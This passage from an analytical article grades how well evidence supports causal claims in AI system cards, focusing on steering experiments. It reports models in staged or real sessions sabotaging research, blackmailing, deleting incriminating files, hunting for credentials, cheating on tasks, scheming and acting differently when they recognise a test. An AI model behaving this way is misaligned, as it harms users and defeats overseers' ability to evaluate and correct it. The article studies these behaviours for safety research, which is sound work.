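| 100 staged opportunities for misconduct | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. For most directions, the steered model took misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, took misaligned actions in about 11% of these scenarios and in over 40% of the research scenarios.

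The researchers also steered the model during 50 longer conversations in which another model played an auditor. Several directions increased behaviour the auditor flagged as misaligned. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random sparse autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. On the first set of scenarios, the random features produced no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen features did. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any steering of this size makes the model misbehave. But ten is a small sample. If one in five unrelated features caused misaligned actions, ten random ones would include none of them about 11% of the time. The control also doesn't match the four directions from prompt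 pairs, which had different lengths.

A direction can control a model's answer without being part of how the model normally produces it, so Anthropic also looked at unsteered responses. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 staged prompts, using an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain only a small part of the variation. This second check makes the claim more credible but also shows that the effect may be small.

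The edited activations were probably not realistic. The prompts still contained everything that had led the model to mention a test, but steering suppressed its internal representation of a test. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to produce that combination. Anthropic excluded garbled responses, but abnormal activations can also produce fluent text. In one example, steering led the model to delete incriminating files without the reasoning about the deletion that usually comes with such actions. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have damaged its reasoning.

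The scenarios also weren't very realistic, as the model's frequent remarks about them show. Anthropic lists this as an open problem. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the card for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic similarly writes that it does not trust its extreme scenarios to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to tell test prompts from real ones, and the probes classified existing safety evaluations as tests.

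Adding realistic detail may not be enough to keep a model from suspecting a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in open-weight models, evaluation awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a tool that simulates realistic deployment and used it to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage in four models, though Sonnet 4.5 was one of two that often refused the work. This supports the view that Sonnet 4.5 is fairly well behaved, but it does not show whether evaluation awareness is part of the reason.

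The claim is narrower than its wording suggests, since the tests used only English text and the effect varied from a clear increase to none. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the steering, which suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

The claim rates as "intervention with controls" for staged tests, but its wording isn't limited to them, and as a claim about ordinary use it is an assertion. Even for staged tests, the 8–9% is not an estimate of how much evaluation awareness normally matters, because Anthropic chose the steering strength by looking for the largest effects that left the responses coherent. Anthropic also acknowledges that the directions may combine evaluation awareness with something related to ethics, although none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour.

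A good further test would be to write the same opportunity for misconduct into many plausible tasks, vary only the details that make a task look like a test, and compare the model's actions without altering its activations. A clear difference would support the claim under more realistic conditions. If directions of the same length from unrelated prompt pairs increased misconduct just as much, the claim should get a lower grade.

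A related sentence in the card should get a lower grade. Anthropic writes that the growing activity of the "fake or suspicious content" feature is "likely partially responsible for the model's decrease in misaligned behavior" during training. The feature became more active as behaviour improved, and steering against it made behaviour worse. But many other things changed during training, so the evidence that the feature's growing activity contributed to the improvement is still correlational.

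### Disagreement over control directions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, uses a closer control. The control directions come from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Steering an early version of the model against three directions related to evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The control directions had smaller effects or no clear effect. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from another Anthropic card, where random controls had much smaller effects.

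The method gave less reassuring results when a team at the AI Security Institute repeated it on GLM-5, a model with public weights. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that the team built one control from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering with this control changed the blackmail rate about as much as steering with a direction for evaluation awareness did. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but never did when steered towards the top shelf, where it often mentioned that it was in a test. According to the article, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect. The article is an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so its details need checking against the original.

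A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* posted similar results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The post studies a direction that contrasts grading by a program with grading by a person. At the higher of two steering strengths, the model leaked information in a staged scenario 34% of the time when steered one way and 92% when steered the other, a gap of 58 points. A random direction of the same length produced rates of 94% and 48%, a gap of 46 points. In a scenario involving murder, the difference between the directions was much clearer, with a gap of 70 points for the chosen direction and 18 for the random one. The commenter describes the tests as rushed.

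*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies how the language model OLMo continues stories. A random direction lowered one measured rate by 6.6 points at one strength and by 7.8 points at double that strength. The chosen directions still had the intended effects when compared with the random one, but the paper concludes that a single random direction is only a limited control.

None of this overturns the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where ten random features produced no misaligned actions. But it shows that a steering experiment's result can depend on which control directions researchers choose. Researchers should use many control directions, including some from unrelated prompt pairs, and report the full range of effects instead of an average.

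Steering can work when the right answer is known in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python code with type hints (optional labels) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during evaluations as it would in deployment. This supports the general method, but a difference that researchers trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

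### Emotions and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic makes another claim about an internal feature in the Mythos Preview card. It writes that steering the model along directions for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", "reduces thinking-mode deliberation and increases destructive behavior". Deliberation here means writing out reasoning before acting. Destructive behaviour means taking actions without permission that are hard to undo, such as deleting files the user didn't ask the model to delete.

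To find the emotion directions, the researchers compared the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. They then collected real internal company sessions in which the model had done something destructive while programming. They cut each session off just before the destructive action, steered the model, and let it continue.

Directions for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration and paranoia, and for personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Anthropic calls the result for emotions somewhat unexpected. It tentatively suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think.

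Different directions had opposite effects. This is evidence against general disruption, which would tend to affect the model in the same way whichever direction the researchers chose. But the published comparison has no neutral controls, such as random or unrelated directions, although Anthropic used unrelated directions as controls in the evaluation-awareness experiment in the same card. The researchers also tried many candidates and reported the groups with reliable effects. Some candidates will look reliable by chance, so it would help to repeat the result on sessions not used in the selection.

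The results chart also leaves out the rate of destructive actions without steering. It shows the rate when steering towards an emotion minus the rate when steering away from it. Suppose those two rates are 30% and 20%. If the unsteered rate is 20%, steering towards the emotion increased destructive actions. If it is 30%, steering towards the emotion had no effect, and the whole difference came from steering away.

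In another experiment in the card, Anthropic steered the model along a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where it had searched for login credentials it lacked. Steering in either direction reduced the searching. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when steered away from the feature, and refused when steered towards it. Subtracting the rate of searching with steering in one direction from the rate with steering in the other could have made the feature look unimportant.

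Anthropic checked the emotion directions in unsteered sessions. Positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless moments in similar sessions, while negative emotions and careful traits were less active. However, the model was about to deliberate in all the harmless moments, so the difference may indicate whether the model is about to deliberate, not whether it is about to act destructively. Comparing destructive actions with harmless actions that the model took without deliberating would distinguish these two possibilities.

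These test inputs come from actual work, so they are much more realistic than the staged scenarios for Sonnet 4.5. The edits to the activations are less realistic, because the researchers added the same direction at every position in the text, whereas a natural representation of an emotion changes from moment to moment. Anthropic also cautions that these directions represent the emotions of any character in the text, so the experiment does not show that the model itself felt relaxed.

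The researchers chose these sessions from internal use because something destructive had happened in them, so the sessions do not represent ordinary programming. The researchers also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which the problem was more pronounced. Anthropic believes such actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, but reports that the successor, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

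The claim's grade is "intervention without controls". It would rise by one grade if the researchers reported the rate without steering, also steered along random and unrelated directions of the same length, and found that the emotion directions still had a clearly different effect. To test whether the effect works through deliberation, they could require the model to deliberate in every run. If steering then made no difference to destructive actions, that would support Anthropic's explanation. If the difference remained, the emotion directions would have to affect the model's actions in some other way as well.

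The claim that these directions represent emotions needs a separate test. The direction for "relaxed" may partly represent the idea that a task is going well, which could make any model less likely to stop and check. The researchers could build a direction from emotionless reports of work that is on track and work that is not, and see whether that direction has the same effect.

### Safety training and harmful requests

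Anthropic also writes in the Sonnet 4.5 card that "we implemented a new safety training pipeline", and then reports that the model handles harmful requests better than its predecessors. A reader could easily infer from the order of events that the pipeline caused the improvement. That would be a causal claim about a training step, which the card does not make outright.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
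| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.22% | 0.15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 60%, from 1.78% to 0.71%. The difference is 1.07 percentage points. Combining Anthropic's margins of error for the two models gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 refuses more requests of every kind.

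But the two models differ in much more than their safety training. The table also shows that Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by 1.49 points before the new pipeline existed, so improvements of this size can come from changes other than the pipeline.

Realism concerns only the requests here, because no one edited an input or an activation. The requests were single messages in English, and Anthropic notes that the models now do almost too well on them for the test to be informative. On a harder test with ambiguous requests, Sonnet 4.5 performed about the same as Sonnet 4 overall, but clearly better on subjects such as deadly weapons.

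The evidence for the pipeline's effect is correlational. Anthropic could raise the evidence's grade by training copies of the same starting model with the old and new pipelines, several times each. It already keeps versions without harmlessness training, which it uses to test dangerous capabilities. Comparing one of these with the final model would show what that training achieves as a whole, but not what the new pipeline added.

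OpenAI has studied deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that this training substantially reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It adds that some covert actions remain and that part of the improvement reflects evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested. If so, the training may well have reduced scheming less in ordinary use than in tests. Even a well-controlled comparison of models in staged tests would therefore justify a high grade only for the claim that scheming fell in tests.

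The Mythos Preview card comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Anthropic took sessions in which the finished model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both that model and its pretrained version continue them. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. Because the finished model was developed from the pretrained one, this comparison is an intervention, but it measures the combined effect of every stage of training after pretraining. Anthropic also notes that the text before the cut may already have steered the pretrained model towards misbehaviour.

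Anthropic then suggests that some of these effects came from "training data that specifically reinforced highly related behaviors". It based this partly on a search of the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the misbehaviour. The matches show that the model was trained on similar examples, but not that it would behave differently without them. This narrower claim is therefore an association, and Anthropic's cautious wording suits the evidence. Retraining without those examples, perhaps with a smaller model, would test whether they contributed to the behaviour.

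### A system prompt and child safety

Outsiders can test some claims about safeguards. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that weaknesses in some areas of child safety were "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's messages. This safeguard is therefore part of the model's input, and anyone who can run the model with a system prompt of their choice can vary it.

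The sentence gives no failure rates from before and after the update, so on its own it is an assertion. Adding failure rates for the same model on the same conversations, with the old and new prompts, would make it an intervention without controls. "Largely" also needs a definition, such as removing at least three-quarters of the failures.

Suppose an invented test uses 400 conversations with each prompt, and failures fall from 4% to 1%. If the two sets of conversations are different, the margin of error is

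1.96·√(0.04·0.96/400 + 0.01·0.99/400) = 0.022

The failure rate then falls by 3 percentage points, give or take 2.2. That is enough to show an improvement, but not to show that three-quarters of the failures went away.

The tester should also try the old prompt with an equally long addition on an unrelated topic, since any extra text may change the model's answers. Harmless questions about children, such as those from parents and teachers, would show whether the update makes the model refuse too much. The harmful and harmless conversations should each include several turns, because people rarely send a chat service just one message.

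Changing the system prompt is a realistic intervention because Anthropic made the same change. To run this test, an outsider would need the exact wording of both versions, access to the same version of the model, and Anthropic's permission to send harmful requests on this subject. The result would apply to claude.ai but not to other companies' products, which run the model with their own system prompts. Anthropic does not present the update as a complete solution and says it is working to correct the weaknesses in future models through training.
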